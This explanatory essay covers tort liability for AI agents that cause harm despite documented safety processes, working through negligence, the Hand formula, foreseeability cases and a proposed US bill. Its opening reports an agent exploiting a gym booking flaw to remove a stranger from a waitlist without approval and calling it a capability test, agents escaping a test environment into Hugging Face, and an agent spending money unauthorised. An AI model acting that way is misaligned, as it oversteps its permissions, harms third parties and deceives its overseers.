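# Liability and blame when an AI agent causes harm despite a documented, reasonable safety process

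## When a careful developer's AI agent still causes harm

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases, with little human direction. When an agent damages a stranger's property or business, the stranger's claim usually falls under tort law, which lets an injured person seek compensation from a wrongdoer with whom they had no contract. Courts developed tort law mostly around careless people and faulty goods. Agents are an awkward case because the company that built one may have assessed the risks, tested the system, documented its work and monitored the agent after release, and the agent may still do damage that nobody at the company ordered or wanted.

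A small incident in Australia has most of the features of such a case. In August 2026 ABC News, the Australian public broadcaster, reported on a man who had asked his AI assistant to get him into a fully booked fitness class. The assistant reportedly found a security flaw in the gym's booking system and reserved classes for him well beyond the normal booking window. He then asked about moving up a waiting list. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) reports that the system had no safeguard to stop one customer from cancelling another's reservation, and that the agent used this gap to remove a stranger from the list. AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber-security response team, added that the agent described the removal as a test of its capabilities and later said it could not restore the place. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's signals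 intelligence and cyber-security agency, noted that the user had never explicitly approved the removal.

The loss in the gym incident was only a place in a queue, but the story broke within days of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* presented the gym incident as a glimpse of what may follow as agents gain access to more accounts and websites.

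A developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent. In the gym case, the developers were Anthropic, which trained the Claude model, and the makers of OpenClaw, the platform through which the man ran it. A deployer is a business that uses an agent in its own service or operations. The gym case had none, since the man was running the agent for himself. He was the user, the person who gives the agent its task. The member who lost a place was a third party, someone harmed who neither built, deployed nor used the agent. The gym was arguably a third party too, although its own software made the harm possible. Commercial cases tend to involve more parties, with a cloud provider and a firm that customised the agent coming between the model's maker and the user.

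The agent's technical design helps to explain its behaviour. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries describe an agent as a large language model connected to tools, outside data, a memory and a planning routine. The model interprets the request and picks the next step. People give agents goals without spelling out the means, which makes agents useful but also causes problems, because a request like "move me up the list" doesn't specify that other people's bookings are off limits. The agencies use the term "specification gaming" for shortcuts that technically achieve a goal while defeating its intention. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because they require a restart.

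Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, sort harmful failures by cause. A system may not be good enough for the job, it may be able to do the job but pursue an aim that conflicts with the user's (misalignment), or a user may deliberately use it to do harm. The gym agent was plainly capable, and nobody told it to hurt anyone, so its failure was misalignment. Weil and colleagues expect failures of ability to become rarer as the technology improves, while misalignment may do more damage as agents become more capable.

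### The safety process and the risk it leaves

A documented safety process is the recorded set of steps a company takes to find and reduce an agent's risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups the usual practices into identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the whole effort. A company whose agent repairs computer servers might carry out these steps as follows.

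Staff start with threat modelling, which means listing the ways the agent could do damage, such as logging in to the wrong machine or deleting a file that it has classed as a duplicate. They then run the agent on many trial tasks in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do no real harm, and a "red team" acts as an adversary and tries to provoke failures. Staff fix the faults they find. They also limit the damage an undiscovered fault could do. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends giving the agent only the permissions its task requires, having a human approve consequential steps, widening the agent's access and autonomy in phases, and keeping the means to reverse its changes. Somebody senior decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. After release, the company monitors the agent, logs its actions and has a plan for incidents. Each stage produces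 documents that a court would later read.

All this lowers the risk. Testing exposes faults while they are still easy to fix, narrow permissions limit the damage any one mistake can do, and monitoring helps someone step in sooner. Some risk remains for two main reasons.

One reason a careful developer can miss a harmful failure is that the failure is too rare to show up in testing. Suppose an agent damages an outsider's property once in every 500,000 tasks on average, and the developer tests it on 10,000 tasks. The chance that every test passes is 0.999998 to the power of 10,000, or about 98%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the developer would need to run about 1.5 million tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes the same mismatch in language models generally, where evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries but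 models in use process billions a day.

They also found a partial solution. They estimated the probability that a model would misbehave on each prompt, rather than recording only whether it did, then measured how the highest of those probabilities grew as they added prompts and extrapolated from that trend. In tests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a good result for such a hard problem, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for anyone budgeting for claims. The method also relies on the test prompts resembling the ones real users will send.

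That assumption leads to the other reason, that real use differs from testing. Bengio and colleagues conclude that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system will fail, because the possible uses are too varied, and that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. The risk that remains after every reasonable precaution is called residual risk, and for agents both its size and its form are uncertain.

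### An invented example

The following case is invented, and it assumes the developer has a better-founded estimate of the failure rate than most companies could produce today.

Suppose a developer sells an agent that performs 1,000,000 tasks a year for its customers. Testing put the chance of damage to an outsider at 1 in 500,000 tasks, and the average loss when damage occurs is $1 million. The developer should expect two incidents and $2 million of harm a year, or $2 per task. One day a customer's booking service goes down, and the customer asks the agent to restore it. While doing so, the agent alters a server belonging to an unrelated company and destroys that company's records, causing a $1 million loss. The customer is the deployer, its employee who typed the request is the user, and the company that lost its records is the third party. The developer has fully documented its risk assessment,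 tests, release decision and monitoring.

Two incidents a year is only an average. If failures are independent, about one year in seven will have no incidents and about one in seven will have four or more, even if the developer's conduct never changes. So nobody can judge how careful the developer was from the number of victims in a single year. If the testing estimate was wrong by a factor of ten, which Jones and colleagues' results make quite possible, the true average could be twenty incidents a year or one every five years.

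### Paying, preventing and blaming

People arguing about a case like this often treat three separate questions as one: who should compensate the victim, which rule would best prevent such harm, and who, if anyone, deserves blame.

For the company that lost its records, compensation matters most. It had no contract with the developer, no say in how anyone used the agent and no share in the benefits. It lost just as much however good the developer's test reports were. The money need not come from someone who did wrong. It could come from an insurer, or from the developer, which might cover the expected cost by adding $2 to the price of each task. Weil and colleagues suggest that compulsory insurance for developers or deployers could guarantee victims some minimum protection, much as compulsory motor insurance does. They also point out that some users of AI will have too few assets to pay a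 large award, so a rule that makes the user pay can leave victims uncompensated even after they win in court.

Liability can help prevent future harm by giving companies a financial reason to spend more on safety. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) explains that a company may decline to take extra precautions if they would cost more than the claims it expects to face. Liability does the most good when it falls on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Herbosch argues that this is generally the developer, who chooses the training data, design and safeguards, but not always. For example, a doctor who knows a diagnostic tool's error rate and relies on it blindly is better placed than the toolmaker to prevent the resulting injury. Herbosch also worries about imposing liability too readily, because a developer that must pay for every harm but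 collects only part of the public benefit may hold back a useful product.

The same reasoning can apply to the victim. A company that keeps no backups of its records can suffer a $1 million loss from what would otherwise be a nuisance, and a promise of full compensation gives it less reason to keep them. The rule that compensates the injured company most generously therefore may not be the one that prevents the most damage.

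Blame depends on what people did and what they could have known at the time. If the developer skipped a test that any competent firm would have run, it is to blame for the failure. If it did everything that anyone could reasonably have expected, the failure may be excusable, meaning that nobody deserves blame for the harm. The developer's safety records are therefore important evidence about blame, though they don't affect how much the victim lost.

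So one can consistently hold, on these facts, that the developer should pay the $1 million, that the cheapest improvement would have been for the customer to give the agent narrower access, and that no one behaved badly. If an employee of the customer had instead deliberately used the agent to attack a rival's server, that employee would deserve most of the blame but might be unable to pay.

Decision-makers do not always separate who is to blame from who should pay. In many American states, a victim who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing, while other states only reduce the award in proportion to the victim's fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors in AI cases, cites a finding by Best and Donohue that juries in states with the cut-off were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50%. One explanation is that jurors adjust the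 blame to get the payment they want. However, the cases that reach juries may also differ between states.

### The main legal rules

Under negligence, a defendant pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible actor in its position would have taken, given what it could have known at the time. The injured company would have to prove both that failure and that it caused the loss. Herbosch regards both as hard to prove with AI, because the harm may come from substandard development or from the inherent imperfection of an otherwise excellent system.

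In a product liability case, the court examines the product, and a commercial seller is liable for injuries caused by defects in its design, manufacture or accompanying information. American lawyers call this strict liability, but according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), it has moved closer to negligence for design and warning defects, since the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that an adequate warning was missing. In the European Union, software and AI systems count as products under a revised directive that member states must write into national law by December 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

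Full strict liability makes a defendant pay for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and carry a high risk even when conducted carefully, and some scholars would extend it to AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) would keep an inquiry into fault for many cases involving agents, but accepts that a purely strict rule compensates victims better when evidence of how the human and the system interacted is unavailable.

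The liability rule determines who bears the $1 million loss in the hypothetical case. Under full strict liability, the developer pays, and its documented safety process is no defence. Under product liability, the outcome depends largely on whether a reasonably safer version of the agent was possible. Under negligence, if a court accepts that the developer took reasonable care, the company whose records were destroyed recovers nothing from the developer and must seek the money from the customer or its own insurer, or absorb the loss itself.

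Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current American law he does not expect judges who see AI as useful to society to hold its makers strictly liable. An injured company would then have to prove that the developer was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its agent, while the industry is still working out what reasonable safety practice is.

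## Reasonable care: what negligence law requires

A stranger who sues in negligence has to prove that four things are more likely true than not: the defendant owed them a duty of care, it breached that duty by taking less than reasonable care, the breach caused the harm, and the harm is of a kind the law compensates. American states set these rules separately, mostly through court decisions, so the details vary. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) examines how these rules would apply to the people who build AI systems, and much of its analysis carries over to businesses that deploy those systems.

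Defendants seldom contest duty, because most courts now recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. A developer that releases an agent able to log in to servers owes that duty to server owners. A deployer that connects the agent to its own network owes it to outsiders the agent can reach from there. Choi expects some courts to make an exception for distant victims whom nobody could have had in mind at release. People also have no general duty to stop a third party from doing harm, and a developer might argue that its agent is such a third party. Choi thinks a similar argument about causation is unlikely to succeed, because the developer released a volatile system without proper controls.

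Most of the argument is about breach. A developer can breach its duty in how it designs, tests, releases or maintains the agent. A deployer can do so in how it chooses the agent, gives it access, instructs it or supervises it. A deployer can be careless even with a well-made agent, for example by giving it an administrator's password for a job that needs only permission to read files.

To prove causation, the victim must show that the harm would not have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care, not merely that the agent caused it. Suppose the developer in the invented example left out a permission check that would have stopped half of all such incidents. The company that lost its records must show that the check would more likely than not have stopped its own incident, and the 50% figure alone falls just short of that. The company might succeed if the agent's logs show that it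 used a login the check would have blocked. Without such logs, the company could lose even though the developer was plainly careless. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares such problems with medical malpractice, where nobody can be certain that a patient would have recovered with proper treatment. Some American states compensate patients for the lost chance of a better outcome. The same approach here would give the company $500,000 for its $1 million loss.

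There is also a legal side to causation, called proximate cause, which excludes harm that was too remote or unforeseeable.

Finally, the victim must have suffered an actual injury. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The police may fine the driver, but no one can sue. Likewise, a developer that skips the permission check but, by luck, harms no one is not liable in negligence, however reckless the decision was.

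### An objective standard that rises with expertise

Courts compare the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position, so sincere effort is no defence. A newly licensed teenager has to drive as carefully as everyone else on the road. Choi applies the same rule to AI, so an unpaid hobbyist and a paid engineer who build models must both know the techniques in common use. Neither has to adopt cutting-edge research that few people use. Following the industry's habits helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win, because the whole industry may be careless.

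The comparison does account for the skills that a role demands. Choi suggests that a court might expect a person who trains models to have the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, but hold a person who cleans training data only to the standard of a high school or college graduate. By the same logic, a laboratory that employs specialists in agent safety will find it hard to plead ignorance of a hazard those specialists write about. A florist who uses the laboratory's agent to answer customers' emails can more easily plead ignorance, but should still read the warnings that came with the product.

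The best-known test for how much a developer should spend on precautions comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore since the previous day, and could have called for help in time to save it if he had been aboard. Hand decided whether the owner was at fault for the attendant's absence by weighing the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Under his test, an owner is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours.

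P multiplied by L is the expected harm. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when its cost is less than the expected harm it would prevent. The comparison uses the harm prevented, rather than the total expected harm, because few precautions remove a risk completely.

### The formula applied to the example

With no further precautions, the developer expects two incidents and $2 million of harm a year. One of the two precautions it is considering is an automated permission check, which blocks the agent from changing any system the customer hasn't listed. The check costs $0.5 million a year and halves the expected harm, preventing $1 million of it. Because the check costs less than the harm it prevents, a developer that leaves it out is negligent.

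With the check in place, the developer could also have a person approve every action the agent takes outside the customer's own systems. That would cost $3 million a year and prevent three quarters of the remaining $1 million of harm. Reasonable care doesn't require the developer to spend $3 million to prevent $0.75 million of harm.

| Precautions | Cost per year | Expected harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
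| None | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Permission check | $0.5 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Check and human approval | $3.5 million | $0.25 million | $3.75 million |

The check alone gives the lowest total, which is why economists like the rule. A developer that installs it has taken reasonable care. Its agent will still cause about $1 million of harm a year, from an average of one incident, and the victims can't recover that money from the developer in negligence.

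That result depends on which precautions people think of. In a lawsuit, the victim's lawyer names a particular step that the defendant left out, and both sides argue about that step. Suppose an expert witness showed that staff could prevent half of the remaining harm by reviewing only the riskiest tenth of outside actions, at a cost of $0.3 million. The developer would then be negligent for omitting this partial review, even though reviewing every action would be a waste of money. The example assumes that nobody can identify a precaution like this, whose benefit exceeds its cost.

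Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually tell them to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the main considerations, but doesn't require multiplying them. The formula is best understood as a way to structure arguments about care, and it can go wrong in several ways.

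### Where the formula runs into trouble

The most practical difficulty is that nobody knows P. The permission check is worth its cost if the agent would otherwise cause more than one incident a year, and human approval is worth its cost at more than eight. The developer's estimate of two lies between those thresholds, but as Jones and colleagues' forecasts showed, it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. At twenty incidents a year, approval would prevent $7.5 million of harm for $3 million, and the developer would be negligent without it. At one incident every five years, even the permission check would cost more than it saved.

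A court would judge the developer by the estimate it could reasonably have made at the time, even if the true rate turned out to be different. But taking reasonable care includes estimating the risk. If another $50,000 of testing could have shown whether a $3 million precaution was needed, the developer would struggle to defend a guess. The developer also has to keep revising the estimate after release. If an agent is expected to cause one incident a year, the chance of it causing four or more in its first three months is about one in 7,500. A developer that saw four and changed nothing would no longer be acting on a reasonable estimate.

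Catastrophic losses make the problem worse. If the agent also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of disabling a payment network at a cost of $50 billion, that adds $5 million a year to the expected harm. If human approval would prevent three quarters of that harm, it is now clearly worth its $3 million cost. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it isn't. No test can distinguish between those two probabilities, so the answer depends on a number that is more or less a guess.

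The threat of a lawsuit is also a weak incentive here, because a developer worth $1 billion can't lose more than $1 billion. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing everything costs it, on average, $100,000 a year. An average may also be the wrong measure, because most people would pay extra to avoid a small chance of ruin, while the formula treats that chance as equal to a steady stream of minor losses with the same average cost.

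It also matters who bears the costs. The $3 million for human approval may include the time customers lose waiting for it. If a court counts that time, it weighs the convenience of people who chose to use the agent against damage to people who didn't. Customers can bargain over the risks they take, perhaps by accepting a less cautious agent at a lower price, but the company that lost its records had no such chance. Yet if a court ignored benefits to users altogether, it would have to treat many useful activities as negligent, including driving an ambulance fast.

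Some people have a deeper objection, that a company has no right to damage a stranger's property just because prevention would be expensive. Juries can share this view. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto's fuel tank, after evidence that managers knew of the danger and of inexpensive fixes. The jury had awarded $125 million. Ford's conduct would probably have failed the Hand formula anyway, since the fixes cost little compared with the burns and deaths they would have prevented. Still, a developer that writes down "human approval not worth it" should expect a victim's lawyer to quote those words in court.

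Taken literally, the objection implies that ordinary driving violates pedestrians' rights, since every driver imposes some risk on them and a speed limit of ten miles an hour would save lives. Few people accept that. A milder version gives the stranger's safety extra weight. British workplace safety law does this by requiring employers to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Human approval in the example costs four times as much as the harm it would prevent. People could disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate, but under the Hand formula the developer wins easily. Another option is strict liability, which lets the developer skip the precaution but makes it pay for the damage.

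### When the loss is only money

The calculations so far count every dollar of harm equally, but American negligence law treats physical harm differently from purely financial loss. Choi describes bodily injury and property damage as the standard cases. A victim can recover lost wages or medical bills that follow from a physical injury. Courts often dismiss claims for pure economic loss, which is financial loss without physical harm, such as lost profits or lost goodwill. They reason that these losses are hard to measure and can spread almost without limit, and that businesses can divide such risks by contract.

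This matters for AI agents because they mostly act on data, accounts and money. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions a reported case in which OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent someone's money without authorisation. A user in that position at least has a contract with the company, but a stranger who loses money because of someone else's agent has no contract to rely on.

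It isn't clear whether destroyed records count as damaged property. Courts have disagreed in insurance disputes over similar wording. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona found that Ingram Micro, a distributor whose computers lost their programming in a power cut, had suffered physical damage. In 2003 a federal appeals court, in a case about America Online's software, held that computer data is not tangible property.

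Suppose the company in the example runs a warehouse. If a court treats the company's records as property, the company can recover the cost of rebuilding them and probably the profits it lost in the meantime. The shops that got no deliveries that week lost only sales, and most courts would give them nothing. But Choi notes that a minority of courts allow recovery for purely economic loss when they can confine it in some identifiable way, that the bar on such recovery doesn't apply to professional malpractice, and that claims over data breaches have sometimes been exempt.

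Besides weakening the victim's claim, the limit reduces the developer's incentive to take care. If 60% of the harm in the example is purely economic, the permission check still prevents $1 million of harm a year and costs $0.5 million. But the developer risks only about $0.4 million a year in valid claims by leaving it out, so it would save money by being careless.

### Arguments over whether negligence is good enough

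Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts lift part of this limit by widening the duty of care, so that victims can recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. If a human contractor knowingly wiped a stranger's server, the owner's claim would not fail because the loss was merely economic. Under the proposal, the same would be true if an AI agent wiped the server. The wider duty presumably would not cover an agent that gave an investor a poor forecast, since making a bad forecast is not a crime.

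The proposal addresses a real gap in current law, which might leave no one liable when an agent does something for which a person would be prosecuted. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil pointed out this gap. Deciding which acts count as serious wrongdoing will be hard, because theft and fraud depend on what the wrongdoer knew and intended, and courts have no settled way to establish either for an agent. They would have to judge by outward behaviour, and cases like the gym booking, where an agent removed a stranger from a waiting list, would be hard to decide because the act was unfair but may not have been serious wrongdoing.

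Even under a wider duty, a plaintiff must still prove breach. Ramakrishnan would make breach easier to prove when a model malfunctions in certain serious ways, but he wants to keep negligence as the main basis of liability. Many earlier writers on AI were hostile to negligence, and he thinks they often had narrower systems in mind, such as self-driving cars. Negligence is general enough to cover the many things a modern model can do. He sees gaps in product liability when a company releases a model openly or uses it only internally. He also argues that negligence takes better account of "externalized benefits", the benefits to the public that a developer can't charge for. If the agent's repairs save other businesses $10 million a year and the developer makes only $1 million in profit, requiring the developer to pay for all $1 million of residual harm could push a valuable product off the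 market.

Ramakrishnan qualifies his defence because he sees a serious flaw in liability generally: it can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. The example shows that this is a problem even under a rule based on care. A developer that runs more tests and discovers a true rate of twenty incidents a year has to start paying $3 million for human approval, while one that never investigates may get by with the cheaper check unless a court finds that it should have investigated. Ramakrishnan concludes that society also needs regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or independent experts checking that developers investigate properly.

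Herbosch has more confidence in existing law. He rejects "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is too unusual for old rules to handle, and argues that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products. He thinks targeted refinements can deal with the real difficulties, which are complexity, opacity and benefits that go to outsiders. He is persuasive on causation, where courts have long dealt with uncertain medical evidence. But he limited his article to "weak" AI, which is built for specific tasks and lacks general intelligence. That describes a tool for reading X-rays better than it describes the agents of late 2026, which improvise on tasks their makers never considered. Ramakrishnan's article, which starts from general-purpose models, is a better guide to those agents.

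Negligence may well remain the main rule whichever of them is right. Ryan Calo predicts that judges who consider an AI useful will not impose strict liability on its makers. His prediction fits Choi's observation that American courts have backed away from strict liability in other areas and returned to rules about reasonable conduct, partly because they see the outcomes as fairer.

By contrast, Hawthorne argues in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (October 2026) that if reasonable care in using agents can't eliminate the risk to third parties, AI companies and their customers must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework at all. In the example, third parties still bear $1 million of losses a year even though the developer is perfectly careful.

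Careful drivers and surgeons also hurt people, and negligence law has always left the victims to bear those losses, so agents are not different merely because they can cause harm despite reasonable care. The doubt about leaving losses with victims is stronger if the harm that remains after reasonable care is unusually large for agents, or if the victims are unusually unable to protect themselves. Both are plausible, since developers can't yet show how small the remaining risk is, and a warehouse company can't know which agents are about to find its server. These are reasons to ask who should bear the remaining risk, but a court hearing a negligence claim has no power to shift the loss to a careful defendant.

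### The AI Agent Accountability Act

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want Congress to create a duty of care covering hacking by AI agents. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors using the existing law must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. This requirement works for human hackers, but it works poorly when an agent breaks into a system without instructions from anyone at the company.

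The bill has separate tests for developers and for operators, the people or businesses that run an agent. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and it failed to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Stanciuc likewise says the developer must put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills.

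So the developer's test is close to negligence, while the operator's is much harder for a victim to meet. Hawley had earlier described a test more favorable to developers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that he planned to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that never thought about the danger might escape liability, which it would not under a "should have known" test.

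The knowledge requirement may not protect developers of advanced agents for long. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly say it didn't know what its agents could do. Most cases would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which a court could judge using the same comparison of costs and prevented harm. The developer in the example would have a good defence because it installed the permission check, but this would not help the victim of the remaining $1 million incident.

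The bill could also help victims sue developers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already allows some private lawsuits, and its definition of loss includes revenue lost while a service is down and the cost of restoring data, which ordinary negligence claims often don't cover. But the Act expressly bars suits for negligent software design. A duty on developers to build in reasonable safeguards would reverse that policy for agents that hack, at least if victims could enforce it themselves. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (2026) reported that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed that Congress let people harmed by an agent's cyberattack sue its developer and deployer. But Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that it was unclear whether an amendment would help, because hacking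 laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

Hawley and Murphy announced the legislation on October 1, 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it, while LaCasse wrote that they had announced plans to do so. It remains a proposal, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of both chambers that month, are preparing their own legislation on company liability. Hawley and Murphy may therefore find more support if they try again.

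## Foreseeability: which harms count as predictable

Negligence law holds people liable only for foreseeable harm, which means harm of a kind that a reasonable person in their position would have recognised as a risk beforehand. This limit matters for AI agents because developers can often say truthfully that nobody at the company imagined what the agent did. Whether that helps them depends on the stage of the case at which they raise it and on how the court describes the harm.

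### Duty, breach and proximate cause

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains how American courts use foreseeability at each of the three stages of a negligence case where it comes up.

At the duty stage, the judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care to people like the victim. A judge who finds that nobody could have foreseen a risk to such people can dismiss the claim before a jury hears it. According to Abungu, courts in Oregon in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable, and courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there are strong policy reasons against one. New York courts examine the details of each case. Courts in a few states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, no longer consider foreseeability at this stage. They agree with the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* that it is a factual question for juries to decide later.

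At the breach stage, the jury considers how likely and how serious the harm looked beforehand, and what precautions were available. Foreseeability is a matter of degree here because it supplies the probability in the Hand formula. The injury that actually followed matters much less. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they expose other people to the same dangers.

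To determine proximate cause, the jury starts from the actual injury and decides whether it was of the same general kind as the risk the defendant carelessly created. A victim who has proved carelessness can still lose at this stage.

Suppose the developer in the invented example left out the $0.5 million permission check. A judge would probably find that the developer owed a duty of care to the owners of servers its agent could reach. A jury applying the Hand formula would find a breach, because the check would have prevented $1 million of harm a year. The jury would then have to decide whether destroying a stranger's records was the kind of harm that made leaving out the check careless.

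### Foreseeing a harm without foreseeing the accident

In *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (Cardozo, 1928), the most famous American case on foreseeability, railway guards pushed a man aboard a moving train and knocked a small package from his arms. It was wrapped in newspaper and looked harmless, but it held fireworks, which exploded. The shock threw down some scales at the other end of the platform, which injured Helen Palsgraf. Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railway had not been negligent towards her, because even if the guards had been careless with the package, nothing about it suggested danger to somebody standing so far away. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, so a careless person may have to compensate even a victim whom nobody would have thought to be in danger. He would have used proximate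 cause to limit liability.

Cardozo's rule protects defendants less than it may seem to. Cardozo added that someone who releases a force known to be destructive isn't always excused just because it takes an unexpected path. A defendant can be liable if some sort of accident was clearly possible, even if nobody could have predicted "the particular method" by which it happened. If the package had been labelled as explosives, the railway might have been liable despite the odd part the scales played in the accident.

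British judges drew a similar line in two cases. The first, *The Wagon Mound*, is named after a ship whose crew carelessly spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour. The oil fouled a nearby wharf, then caught fire during welding work and did far more damage. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. Under *Polemis*, an English decision from 1921, this would not have mattered, because a careless defendant had to pay for all the direct consequences. Simonds (1961), in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd*, gave the judgment of the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia. The Privy Council rejected *Polemis* and held that a defendant must pay only for the kind of damage a reasonable person would have foreseen. The wharf's owners lost because the fire was not foreseeable, even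 though the fouling was.

A few years later, the owners of ships damaged in the same fire also sued and won. They brought different evidence, and the Privy Council decided that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire, which the crew could have avoided at no cost.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while a boy was playing there, and the paraffin vapour exploded and burned him badly. *Remoteness of Damages*, a note in the *Sydney Law Review*, records that the defence lawyer accepted that minor burns were foreseeable but argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind. The House of Lords ruled for the boy. The lamp was "a known source of danger", and it was no defence that it had behaved unpredictably. Many AI agent failures would also involve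 a known source of danger behaving unpredictably.

American courts have also held some injuries foreseeable even though they happened in unusual ways. Abungu cites one such case, in which a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track and into a second crash, which injured a passenger.

The *Restatement (Third)* expresses foreseeability as a risk standard, under which defendants are liable for harm that results from the risks that made their conduct careless. In a standard example, a man who hands a loaded gun to a child is liable if the child shoots somebody, but not if the child drops the gun and breaks a toe, because the gun's weight was not what made it careless to hand it over. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, explains that the jury doesn't have to find that anyone could have foreseen exactly how the damage happened, only that the harm came from a general type of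 risk that a reasonable person would have guarded against. The jury uses its "judgment and common sense" to decide how general that type should be.

### One accident described three ways

Lawyers can argue over how broadly to describe the harm, and the description can decide the case. If the Privy Council had described the loss in *The Wagon Mound* as damage to a wharf from spilled oil, the wharf's owners would have won. If the House of Lords had described the accident in *Hughes* as a paraffin vapour explosion, the boy might have lost. Victims' lawyers therefore describe the harm broadly, and defendants' lawyers describe it narrowly.

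Suppose again that the developer in the example carelessly left out the permission check, and that the check would have prevented the accident. Its agent found an old password in the customer's maintenance notes and used it to log in to a similarly named server that belonged to an unrelated company. The agent mistook the records there for duplicates and deleted them to free up space. A court could describe this accident in at least three ways.

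The broadest description is that an agent damaged an outsider. This was plainly foreseeable, since the developer had estimated the chance from its own tests at 1 in 500,000 tasks, so the company would recover its $1 million. But the description is so broad that it would cover almost anything. If the agent sent a polite email to a stranger, who read it while driving and crashed, the agent would also have contributed to an outsider's loss, even though the crash had nothing to do with the missing permission check.

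A narrower description is that the agent altered a system it was not authorised to touch. This was also foreseeable, because any competent threat model would include an agent logging in to the wrong machine, and the permission check exists to prevent unauthorised changes. The company recovers again, this time for a reason that connects its loss to the developer's carelessness.

The narrowest description is that the agent destroyed these particular records through an old password, a similar server name and a mistaken belief about duplicates. Nobody could have foreseen that exact sequence. If the law required foresight in such detail, the company would lose, and so would nearly every other victim of an agent, because any complicated accident is unique when described fully. *Hughes* and Cardozo's remark about unexpected paths are both authority against requiring such detail.

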